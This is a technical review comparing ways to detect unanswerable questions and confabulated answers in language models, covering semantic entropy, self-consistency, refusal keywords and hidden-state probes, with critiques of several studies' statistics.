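Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question on five datasets and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning.

They defined confabulation more narrowly than this report does, counting only wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They also used a version of the SQuAD dataset without its unanswerable questions because, they said, those questions deliberately induce mistakes and so don't, in practice, cause confabulations of this kind. The 0.790 is therefore good evidence about gaps in a model's knowledge, but it doesn't cover questions written to mislead.

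The audit by Pandey and colleagues is more recent and closer to the problem here. Apple's interface returns only text, so they could not use token probabilities or hidden states. None of the four signals they took from a single response, including its length, had an AUROC above 0.68. Checking consistency across five responses reached 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on maths word problems.

They also tried 110 questions with false premises. The model abstained on 30.9% of these and on 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so refusal was precise but missed most of the false premises. Used alone, it would have an AUROC of about 0.65. When the researchers made the system abstain whenever samples disagreed, confident confabulation fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires several runs per question and withholds a correct answer whenever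 another sample differs.

There is less reason to sample several answers when token probabilities are available. On Yang and colleagues' maths problems, self-consistency with five answers had a macro F1 of 0.78, and semantic entropy had 0.75. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 with about a fifth of the computation.

### Errors that repeat

Comparing repeated answers fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If a wrong answer has an 80% chance of appearing in each sample, five samples will all contain it 33% of the time, and ten samples will 11% of the time. If the chance is 99%, those figures rise to 95% and 90%, so drawing more samples hardly helps.

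Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. For each question a model answered wrongly, they sampled 15 more answers. They counted the error as repeating if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested, across four models and two datasets, how well each signal separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
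|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The contrast for semantic entropy is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by the property it measures. Some of its scores are below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, while repeated errors, by construction, don't. The other rows are more informative. Token probability and P(True) also got worse on repeated errors, but P(True) remained somewhat useful, so asking the model to judge its answer can reveal uncertainty that resampling misses.

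Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between answers to the same question, but about as many or slightly more that repeated. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. These errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one, so comparing answers from two different models may catch many of them.

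Common misconceptions probably cause some repeated errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples.

Training may be another source of confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruct versions, which developers train further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. On 22,267 trivia questions, the instruct versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. When the researchers drew ten more samples for these errors at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B.

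They also tested detectors on 500 confident errors and 500 equally confident correct answers from each model. Self-consistency performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Raising Mistral's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the share of errors that persisted from 94.2% to 44.1%, but AUROC only rose from 0.512 to 0.548. Correct answers presumably became less stable too.

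Final-layer entropy, the next-token entropy defined above, did better, scoring 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. Even when the top token has a probability of at least 0.95, the way the model spreads the remaining probability carries some information. But the answer's probability alone scored 0.661 and 0.723, so entropy added little. It also wasn't strong enough to solve the problem, since discarding the 20% of Mistral's confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to only 77.7%.

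The self-consistency figures need some caution because the same comparison lists false-alarm rates of 0.082 and 0 at 95% recall, which are impossible with AUROCs so close to 0.5. The general finding doesn't rest on those figures alone, since Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruct models.

The study also looked only at answers with a probability of at least 0.95, which are likely to repeat. Self-consistency's near-random score on them means that agreement between samples is poor evidence that a confident answer is right. These confident errors were about 11% of all Mistral's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's. Self-consistency could still work on many of the others, so the score doesn't contradict the good results of Pandey and colleagues.

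### Refusals look like confident answers

Mason and Anand tested whether entropy can identify questions that a model should not answer directly. Half of their 200 questions had known answers, and the rest asked about nonexistent people, fictional diseases, future events and invented citations. Entropy averaged over the response had an AUROC of 0.757 across four small models, compared with 0.63 for response length. On five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, entropy computed from only the five most likely tokens at each step had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.88.

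Entropy was lower for invented citations than for real ones, the opposite of what a detector needs. The models produced the invented ones more confidently, perhaps because a plausible name and year are easy to generate.

Mason and Anand also report that models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy. A learned "I don't know" is as predictable as a correct fact, so entropy can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 50 unanswerable questions with low entropy and confabulates on the other 10. A threshold that doesn't flag confident correct answers won't flag the 40 refusals either, so entropy can catch at most 10 of the 50. Entropy therefore detects fewer unanswerable questions as models learn to decline more of them.

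Some evaluations leave this problem out. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) discards refused responses before scoring semantic entropy and other sampling methods. That is reasonable when refusals are rare and the aim is to find wrong answers, but the scores can't show how a detector behaves on a model that often refuses.

A program can easily detect refusals in the text, so a combined detector could flag a question if most samples refuse or if the samples disagree. In the max([]) example, it would catch both the varied answers and the five refusals, but it would still miss the five identical zeros, which contain neither a refusal nor any disagreement.

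## How do detectors read hidden states?

Even if a model answers max([]) with 0 every time, its hidden state for that question may differ from its hidden state for max([3,1,4]), and a probe may be able to detect the difference.

### Building a probe

Researchers start with questions labelled answerable or unanswerable and split them into training, validation and test sets. They then take four steps:

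1. Run each question through the model once, without letting it write a response.
2. Save the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer.
3. Fit a classifier to the states and labels of the training questions.
4. Choose a threshold using the validation questions.

For a new question, the detector repeats the first two steps, computes a score and compares it with the threshold. In a chatbot, the last prompt tokens are usually markers that the software adds after the user's text.

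In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They first rescaled each number in the hidden state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training questions. On new questions from the dataset they were trained on, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.47 to 0.52, so the method doesn't produce high scores from noise. But the words of the question alone also separate the two classes in some of these datasets.

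### Two linear classifiers

The most common probe is logistic regression, which computes

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b to give each labelled question a high probability of its true label, with a penalty on large weights. The list w is also a direction in hidden-state space, since moving h along it raises the probability.

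The other method only requires averaging. If μ_U is the mean hidden state of the unanswerable questions and μ_A that of the answerable ones, the difference-of-means direction and the score are

v = μ_U − μ_A and s(h) = (h − m)·v / ‖v‖,

where m is the midpoint between the two means and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A positive score means that h is closer to the unanswerable mean.

The table applies both methods to three invented matched pairs, in which each hidden state has two numbers. The means are (2, 2) and (3, 5), so v = (1, 3) and m = (2.5, 3.5). The logistic probe has w = (−3, 3) and b = −3.

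| Pair | Label | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answerable | (0, 0) | −4.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Unanswerable | (1, 3) | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Answerable | (2, 2) | −1.58 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Unanswerable | (3, 5) | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Answerable | (4, 4) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Unanswerable | (5, 7) | 4.11 | 0.95 |

With thresholds of 0 and 0.5, the logistic probe gets all six questions right, while the difference of means misses (1, 3) and wrongly flags (4, 4). The pairs are spread along the diagonal (1, 1), perhaps because they are about different topics. The vector v points partly along that diagonal, so topic affects its score. The logistic probe's score is unaffected because its direction is perpendicular to the diagonal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says more generally that logistic regression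 can separate classes better when the line between their means isn't the best direction for separating them.

In this example, making a question unanswerable always moves its state by (1, 3), which the difference of means, v, matches exactly, while the logistic direction is 63° away. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the means of paired data cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. This cancellation applies only to the direction, so a new question's topic still affects its score.

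The two directions also differ in real models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports an angle between them that is, by coincidence, also 63°, for separating upcoming refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that the two methods were about equally good at telling true statements from false ones, but the difference of means had more influence on the model's output.

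Either score needs a threshold. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) choose the one that minimises √((1 − r)² + f²), where r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate on the validation questions. A threshold with r = 0.80 and f = 0.15 gives 0.25, which is better than the 0.32 given by r = 0.90 and f = 0.30. This rule weights misses and false alarms equally, which won't suit every application.

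### Unanswerable questions that models answer anyway

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* that hidden states encode whether a question is answerable, even when the model answers it anyway. They gave three models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, questions paired with a passage of text. A question was unanswerable if the passage didn't contain the answer. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The probe's input was the final-layer state of the first generated token, which comes just after the last prompt token.

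The table compares the probe with the models' own abstentions. The hint is an instruction on what to reply if the model can't answer from the passage. The last column follows from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| Dataset | F1, abstention | F1, abstention with hint | F1, probe without hint | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.37–0.46 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.67 |
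| Natural Questions | 0.06–0.22 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.82 |
| MuSiQue | 0.07–0.17 | 0.54–0.75 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.57 |

MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, gives the clearest evidence. Without the hint, one of the models, Flan-UL2, had an F1 of 0.07, so it abstained on fewer than one in ten unanswerable questions. The probe had an F1 of 0.78 for the same model, so most of the unanswerable questions it detected must be ones that the model answered. The similar result on Natural Questions is weaker evidence, because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable and flagging every question would give an F1 of 0.82.

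Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in three dimensions. The unanswerable questions that a model answered tended to lie between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it recognised. In another test, they had the models keep several candidate responses instead of just the most likely one. The more candidates a model kept, the more often one of them was an abstention.

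Adding a simple hint to the prompt closed most of the gap between the models' behaviour and the probe, and on SQuAD the models did slightly better than the probe. So the models could often act on the information when the prompt mentioned the option of not answering. But the hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

Later work has repeated the basic result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports 85% to 90% accuracy for linear probes on SQuAD. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on either SQuAD or MuSiQue, tested them on the other, and found AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90 across their six models.

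### Choosing a direction by its effect

Slobodkin and colleagues trained their probe only to classify questions, while Lavi and colleagues wanted a direction that also affects whether the model abstains. Their prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. For each layer and each marker token after the user's text, they compute the difference between the mean hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions. Each difference is a candidate direction.

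They then test each candidate on separate validation questions by adding it to the hidden state at its own layer and token, letting the model finish processing the prompt, and recording the probability p of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The candidate's steering score is the average of log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 scores 0, and 0.9 scores 2.2. The candidate with the highest score becomes the detector's direction. This direction always came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B-IT.

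Lavi and colleagues used the three datasets above and RepLiQA, whose passages are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. They took 4,000 questions from each dataset, half of them unanswerable, and used 1,200 to compute directions, 800 to choose the direction and threshold, and 2,000 for testing. The table shows the results when the questions for all three steps came from the same dataset.

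| Dataset | Llama recall | Llama false-alarm rate | Gemma recall | Gemma false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| RepLiQA | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Natural Questions | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| MuSiQue | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The average macro F1 was 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma. A logistic probe scored higher, at 86.5% and 87.8%. Both methods beat the models' own abstentions, even when the prompt included an option to abstain.

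Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions, attributed 53 of the errors to the direction, and found that another 26 questions were mislabeled. One question asked where in the body the ileum is and was labeled "unanswerable", although the passage described the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine.

### Transfer to other datasets

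The direction's main advantage over the logistic probe was on datasets that neither was fitted on, where recall fell by an average of only 7.4% for the direction and 30.2% for the probe. But average recall is misleading here because it hides how poorly the threshold transferred between datasets. On Llama, the direction and threshold from SQuAD caught 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but also flagged 83.6% of the answerable ones. Those from MuSiQue caught only 18.5% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, with almost no false alarms.

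Macro F1 is a fairer measure because it also counts false alarms. By that measure, the direction scored an average of 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the logistic probe on SQuAD, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, but 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue.

Lavi and colleagues then kept each direction but chose a new threshold using labelled questions from the target dataset. With this change, the MuSiQue direction caught 78.1% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions with a false-alarm rate of 13.0%, close to the result for SQuAD's own direction. On average, transferred directions came within 2.6% of directions computed on the target dataset. However, the direction from Natural Questions still flagged 70.7% of MuSiQue's answerable questions on Llama. The comparison with the logistic probe also favours the directions, because the probe didn't get a new threshold. Even so, the results suggest that a direction's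 ranking of questions transfers better than its threshold.

Kamiński and colleagues saw a more extreme version of the threshold problem. For two of their models, a probe trained on other kinds of question flagged 94% to 99% of maths problems and no SQuAD questions, although it usually ranked the questions within each dataset better than chance.

Questions without a passage are a harder test. With new thresholds, the directions from the four reading-comprehension datasets reached F1 scores of 71% to 79% on SelfAware but only 59% to 62% on *CREPE*. If these are macro F1 scores, guessing would give about 50%, so the directions carry little information about false premises. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes trained on SelfAware had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.57 on maths problems with missing information. Removing the part of the hidden state that was predictable from the question's words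 raised the AUROC above 0.65 in three of the six models, so the two kinds of question may have more in common than the low AUROCs suggest.

Probes trained on single questions can also fail on conversations. Kamiński and colleagues built dialogues in which the user reveals the necessary information over several turns. In three of four models, the probes scored at or below chance at the middle and late layers when used to detect whether the user had provided enough information.

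### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test how the direction affects full responses, Lavi and colleagues scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by α, and added it to the hidden state. At α = 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At α = −2, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%.

Adding the direction therefore strongly affects whether the model abstains, but doesn't make it better at abstaining on the right questions. Treated as a yes/no detector, the model has an AUROC of 0.51 at α = 2 and 0.59 at α = −2. Measuring how far the unmodified hidden state lies along the direction is more useful.

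### Predicting whether the model will be right

Two other methods also work before the model answers, but they predict whether its answer will be correct. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately, and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". The method compares the probabilities of the two words without generating either. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.10, the confidence is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

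The full method, Internal Confidence, repeats this calculation on the hidden states of other layers and of several tokens at the end of the prompt, as if each were the final one. It then takes a weighted average of the results. A layer at distance d from the last has a weight proportional to e^(−d²), so the last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the one before it 27%. Token weights have the same form. The method needs no training labels because it uses the model's existing conversion from hidden states to words.

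On trivia, science questions and maths word problems, Internal Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 for a 3.8-billion-parameter model, 0.64 for an 8-billion one and 0.67 for a 14-billion one. It took 0.3 seconds per maths problem on the largest model. The best method that first generated an answer took 25 seconds and scored 0.685, compared with 0.668 for Internal Confidence. The gap was larger on trivia, 0.781 to 0.719. Internal Confidence is therefore most useful when answers are long and a rough warning is enough, for example to decide whether to search for documents first. Chen and colleagues restrict it to questions with definite answers, so these scores don't show how well it detects unanswerable ones.

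In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) run a model on trivia questions and label each question by whether the model answered it correctly. They then compute the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at the question's last token. They test the resulting direction on six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | AUROC across six models |
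|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction transferred to other factual questions and even to sums such as 5 plus 2, but it was nearly useless on problems that need several steps of reasoning. This may be because success on such problems depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken. On trivia itself, a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text did better than the direction for five of the six models. But that classifier transferred much less well, which suggests the direction contains some information about the model and not just the question.

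Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, but the questions that prompted them had lower scores than the questions the models answered incorrectly. They suggest that the direction measures confidence and that a model replies "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low. A model can still be wrong when the score is high. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

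### Access, labels and layers

All these methods need access to the model's hidden states, which in practice usually means having its weights. Most also need labels, though not always many. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got useful results from 160 questions, and with 2,560 they matched the results from their full training set of 48,540. Internal Confidence needs no labels, and neither does Du's unsupervised method, which measures a hidden state's distance from a centroid. *LatentRefusal*, by contrast, trains a more complex, gated probe for database queries.

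The choice of layer can change the conclusions. Kamiński and colleagues first chose the layer that worked best on average over four datasets. At that layer, probes transferred between maths problems and SQuAD with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94. Adding two datasets changed the best layer for three of the six models, and the lowest AUROC for the same transfer fell to 0.38. A researcher who picks the layer after seeing test results will overstate how well a probe works.

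Even a method without training can depend on the choice of layer. Internal Confidence normally gives the most weight to the last layer, but for TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, the most informative layers were in the middle. Chen and colleagues needed 100 labelled questions to find them.

### Decodable information may go unused

A model that has read max([]) probably records in its hidden state that the brackets are empty. A probe trained on similar questions could learn to detect empty brackets and label the question correctly, even if the model never worked out that an empty list has no maximum. If the model did work it out, later layers might not use the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing.

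Experiments on smaller networks show that probes can detect information a network makes little or no use of. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes detected properties well above chance even when they were random noise that could not help with the network's task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the part of the hidden state the probes relied on had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

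Testing whether a language model uses the information about answerability in its hidden states requires a similar intervention. Slobodkin and colleagues changed Flan-UL2's hidden states on SQuAD just enough that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them. The F1 of the model's own abstentions fell from 0.50 to 0.31, which suggests the model was using some of that information. But the share of answerable questions it answered exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change did some general damage too.

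Lavi and colleagues provide less direct evidence by adding the direction to the model's hidden state. This shows that the model responds to the added direction, but not that ordinary differences between questions affect its behaviour in the same way. They also selected the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable", so a strong effect on abstention is partly expected.

Good classification doesn't guarantee even this kind of effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared two probes, fitted to the final layer's state before and after a rescaling step. The probes separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers equally well, but pushing the state along one probe's direction had only half the effect of pushing it along the other's. In the same study, pushing Qwen3-1.7B along a direction that predicted whether its answers would be correct changed few answers,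 and about equally many whichever way the push went.

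## Which signal wins on matched maths, factual and code questions?

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models and questions. Du tested refusal, self-consistency and hidden states on the same matched pairs. Hidden states had the highest AUROC on maths for all three models. On code and facts, the result depended on the model, and Qwen's refusals did better than its hidden states on both.

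### The questions and the three detectors

The three models are Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They are about the same size but come from different companies, so a pattern that appears in all three is less likely to be a quirk of one training method. All three date from 2024, so their refusal behaviour is a poor guide to that of current models.

| Set | Answerable question | Unanswerable partner |
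|---|---|---|
| Maths, 50 pairs | The 6th Fibonacci number | The last Fibonacci number |
| | The greatest common divisor of 24 and 36 | The greatest common divisor of π and √2 |
| Facts, 10 pairs | The currency of Japan | The currency of Atlantis |
| Code, 30 pairs | divmod(10, 3) | divmod(10, 0), which divides by zero |
| | sum([1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) | sum(itertools.count()), which never finishes |

The refusal baseline searches one response for phrases such as "undefined", "cannot", "doesn't exist", "no such", "not defined", "infinite", "ValueError", "TypeError" and "ZeroDivisionError". This list goes well beyond explicit refusals. It flags the statement that max([]) raises a ValueError, which is a correct abstention, but also the statement that a sum is infinite, which some people would call a direct answer. A language-model judge could recognise a corrected premise that uses none of these words,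 so Du goes too far in describing the list as a practical upper bound for detection from text with little compute. Du and Hu later stopped using a keyword list, partly because it wrongly credited responses that gave an ordinary answer and then added an irrelevant warning about errors.

For self-consistency, Du samples five responses at a temperature of 0.7. On maths and code, a program extracts the final answer from each response and subtracts the share of responses that give the majority answer from one. Factual answers are free text, so there the program compares the last lines of every pair of responses using ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words they share, and subtracts the average score from one. This is a crude measure of disagreement because two correct answers, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", have a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.4 and would therefore get a disagreement score of 0.6.

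The hidden-state score takes one pass through the model and no generated text:

1. Take the final layer's hidden state for every token of the question and average them.
2. Subtract the average over all the questions in the run. Maths and factual questions share one run, and code has its own.
3. Average the results for the answerable questions of the same type. This average is the centroid.
4. Compute the cosine distance between each question and the centroid, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

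A larger distance counts as a stronger sign that a question is unanswerable. For example, if each state had only two numbers and the centroid were (3, 4), a question at (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25 with the centroid, and so a distance of 0.04. A question at (−4, 3) would be at a right angle to the centroid and have a distance of 1. In the real maths data, the average distance was 0.65 to 0.68 for answerable questions and 1.04 to 1.06 for unanswerable ones, depending on the model.

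### AUROC on the three sets

| Questions | Model | Hidden states | Self-consistency | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama | 0.841 | 0.624 | 0.630 |
| | Qwen | 0.782 | 0.296 | 0.710 |
| | Mistral | 0.826 | 0.524 | 0.730 |
| Facts | Llama | 0.690 | 0.460 | 0.550 |
| | Qwen | 0.660 | 0.000 | 0.750 |
| | Mistral | 0.710 | 0.470 | 0.550 |
| Code | Llama | 0.774 | 0.441 | 0.633 |
| | Qwen | 0.818 | 0.369 | 0.850 |
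| | Mistral | 0.796 | 0.497 | 0.733 |

Hidden states beat refusal in seven of the nine rows and self-consistency in all nine. Both exceptions are Qwen rows. Du attributes Qwen's code result to its habit of naming the error a bad expression would raise, which the keyword list detects.

The scores are quite uncertain, even with fifty pairs. On maths, a standard approximation that ignores the pairing gives Qwen's 0.782 a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.87, which includes its refusal score of 0.710. On facts, with ten pairs, the interval around Qwen's 0.660 is about 0.42 to 0.90. Refusal won for Qwen on facts and code, but two fewer correct refusals in either set would have reversed the order there.

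### How many questions did each detector catch?

On these balanced sets, the refusal baseline's recall r and false-alarm rate f follow from its AUROC and F1:

r = F1 × (1 − AUROC) / (1 − F1) and f = r − (2 × AUROC − 1).

For Llama on maths, r is 0.413 × 0.370 / 0.587 = 0.26, or 13 of 50, and f is 0.26 − 0.26 = 0. The other eight rows also give whole numbers of questions, which is a check on the method.

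The hidden-state counts have to be worked out differently because the score's AUROC covers all thresholds, while its F1 comes from a single threshold halfway between the two classes' average distances. The sets are small enough that few combinations of hits and false alarms give the reported F1. On Qwen's code questions, for example, only 22 hits and 8 false alarms give an F1 of 0.733. The factual and code counts in the table below are the only ones that fit. On maths, several combinations fit, and the table gives the one most favourable to hidden states.

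| Questions | Model | Refusal: hits / false alarms | Hidden states: F1 | Hidden states: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (50 of each) | Llama | 13 / 0 | 0.714 | 30 / 4 at best |
| | Qwen | 21 / 0 | 0.694 | 34 / 14 at best |
| | Mistral | 23 / 0 | 0.714 | 30 / 4 at best |
| Facts (10 of each) | Llama | 1 / 0 | 0.632 | 6 / 3 |
| | Qwen | 5 / 0 | 0.700 | 7 / 3 |
| | Mistral | 2 / 1 | 0.700 | 7 / 3 |
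| Code (30 of each) | Llama | 8 / 0 | 0.758 | 25 / 11 |
| | Qwen | 22 / 1 | 0.733 | 22 / 8 |
| | Mistral | 14 / 0 | 0.689 | 21 / 10 |

Refusal's weakness is low recall. Across all nine rows, the keyword list flagged 109 of 270 unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 2 of 270 answerable ones. On maths, it flagged no answerable questions but missed more than half of the unanswerable ones for every model.

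The hidden-state score caught more questions than the keyword list in every row but one. The difference in hits means it caught at least 17 questions that the list missed for Llama on maths, 13 for Qwen and 7 for Mistral. This supports Du's claim that the score can detect questions the model does not refuse.

But those extra hits came with false alarms, and the F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.71 on maths barely beat the 0.667 that a detector gets by flagging every question. A detector with an F1 of 0.714 could still be useful if it had 30 hits and 4 false alarms, but not if it had 45 hits and 31 false alarms.

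Hidden states look less impressive when the detectors are compared at a fixed threshold, as Muschelli recommends, than when they are compared by AUROC across all thresholds. As yes/no detectors, Qwen's hidden states have an AUROC of at most 0.70 on maths, compared with 0.71 for refusal, and Mistral's drop to 0.68 on code, compared with 0.73 for refusal. Llama's hidden states still beat refusal on all three question sets.

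Qwen's code results show most clearly why false alarms matter. Both detectors caught 22 of the 30 unanswerable expressions, but hidden states also flagged 8 answerable ones, while refusal flagged only 1. If one question in ten were unanswerable and these rates held, 71% of the refusal flags would be correct, compared with only 23% of the hidden-state flags. Another threshold might do better. A user who can tolerate few false alarms needs to know how many unanswerable questions the score catches at a low false-alarm rate, such as 5%, which neither AUROC nor this F1 shows.

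### Why is self-consistency below 0.5?

Du attributes self-consistency's poor results to models that repeat the same wrong answer in all five samples. Repetition does stop sampling from detecting these errors, but on its own it should pull AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. If a model repeated its answer five times for every question, answerable or not, all the scores would tie at zero and AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

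Qwen's 0.296 on maths must therefore have another cause. To score that low, its samples must have disagreed on at least 21 of the 50 *answerable* questions, which is surprising because these include 17 multiplied by 19 and the 6th Fibonacci number. One likely reason is that the program compares text rather than meaning. If it extracts "323" from one response and a word from the end of another, it treats two correct answers as different. Du acknowledges that the score relies on matching strings and calls it a lightweight proxy for semantic entropy.

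On factual questions, Qwen's AUROC was 0.000, which means that every answerable question had more disagreement than every unanswerable one. Du attributes this to Qwen giving refusal-like responses even to answerable questions, which removed the disagreement. Du's own refusal scores contradict this, since they imply that the keyword list flagged none of Qwen's ten answerable factual questions. The refusals could have used words outside the list, or appeared only in the five samples, but a lack of disagreement would still give an AUROC of about 0.5, not a perfectly reversed ranking. Perhaps Qwen's responses to unanswerable questions shared stock phrases, which raise ROUGE-1, while its correct answers varied in wording.

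Du omits F1 for self-consistency because even the best threshold gave 0.667 in every case, and infers that the score was nearly constant. Lipton and colleagues proved that an uninformative score gives this value on a balanced set, but a score that ranks questions in reverse gives it too. The safest conclusion from these results is that this particular implementation of self-consistency failed.

A better sampling method might have scored higher, and Du lists the lack of full semantic entropy as a limitation. Du and Hu later tested semantic entropy for Llama on what appear to be the same 50 maths pairs. With ten samples per question, its AUROC was 0.625, almost the same as the crude score's 0.624 and far below the 0.841 for hidden states. So string matching doesn't explain the gap between sampling and hidden states for Llama, though it may for Qwen, whose crude score was much worse.

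### A centroid built from the questions it scores

Du computes the centroid from the same answerable questions that the detector then scores. Each answerable maths question contributes one-fiftieth of the centroid, while the unanswerable questions contribute nothing, so the answerable ones are closer to it partly because they were used to compute it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", because the same data both define a measure and test it.

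This can push AUROC close to 1 even when the hidden states contain no information about the questions. Suppose they were random lists of thousands of numbers, so that any two were nearly at right angles. Each of the 50 answerable questions would still have a cosine of about 1/√50 = 0.14 with their average, because the average includes it, while each unanswerable question would have a cosine near 0. Almost all the answerable questions would therefore be closer to the centroid. Actual hidden states have far more in common than random lists, so the effect on them should be smaller, but its size is unknown.

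Code has another problem. Du subtracts the average of the 60 code questions, half of which are unanswerable, so the averages of the two classes must add up to zero and therefore point in exactly opposite directions. The same would happen with any split of the questions into two equal groups.

Du's significance test does allow for both effects. It shuffles the labels 5,000 times, rebuilds the centroid each time, and counts how often the gap in average distance is at least as large as with the real labels.

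| Questions | Gap in average distance | p, Llama | p, Qwen | p, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.37–0.39 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Facts | 0.06–0.10 | 0.498 | 0.566 | 0.360 |
| Code | 0.29–0.41 | 0.113 | 0.008 | 0.155 |

The maths gap is clearly real. The factual gap is about as large as random labels would produce, so the hidden-state AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71 on facts may reflect only chance.

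On code questions, Du reports that the two classes differ by 1.01 to 1.31 standard deviations and attributes the weak p-values to high variance and too few pairs. But with 30 questions in each group, a difference of 1.01 standard deviations would normally give a p-value well below 0.001. The p-values of 0.113 and 0.155 must therefore mean that shuffled labels often produce a large gap too. More pairs would help, but so would a cleaner design. The code AUROCs of 0.77 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral should be compared with the AUROC from shuffled labels, which could be well above the usual baseline of 0.5. The refusal baseline is not inflated in this way, so comparing the two signals favours hidden states.

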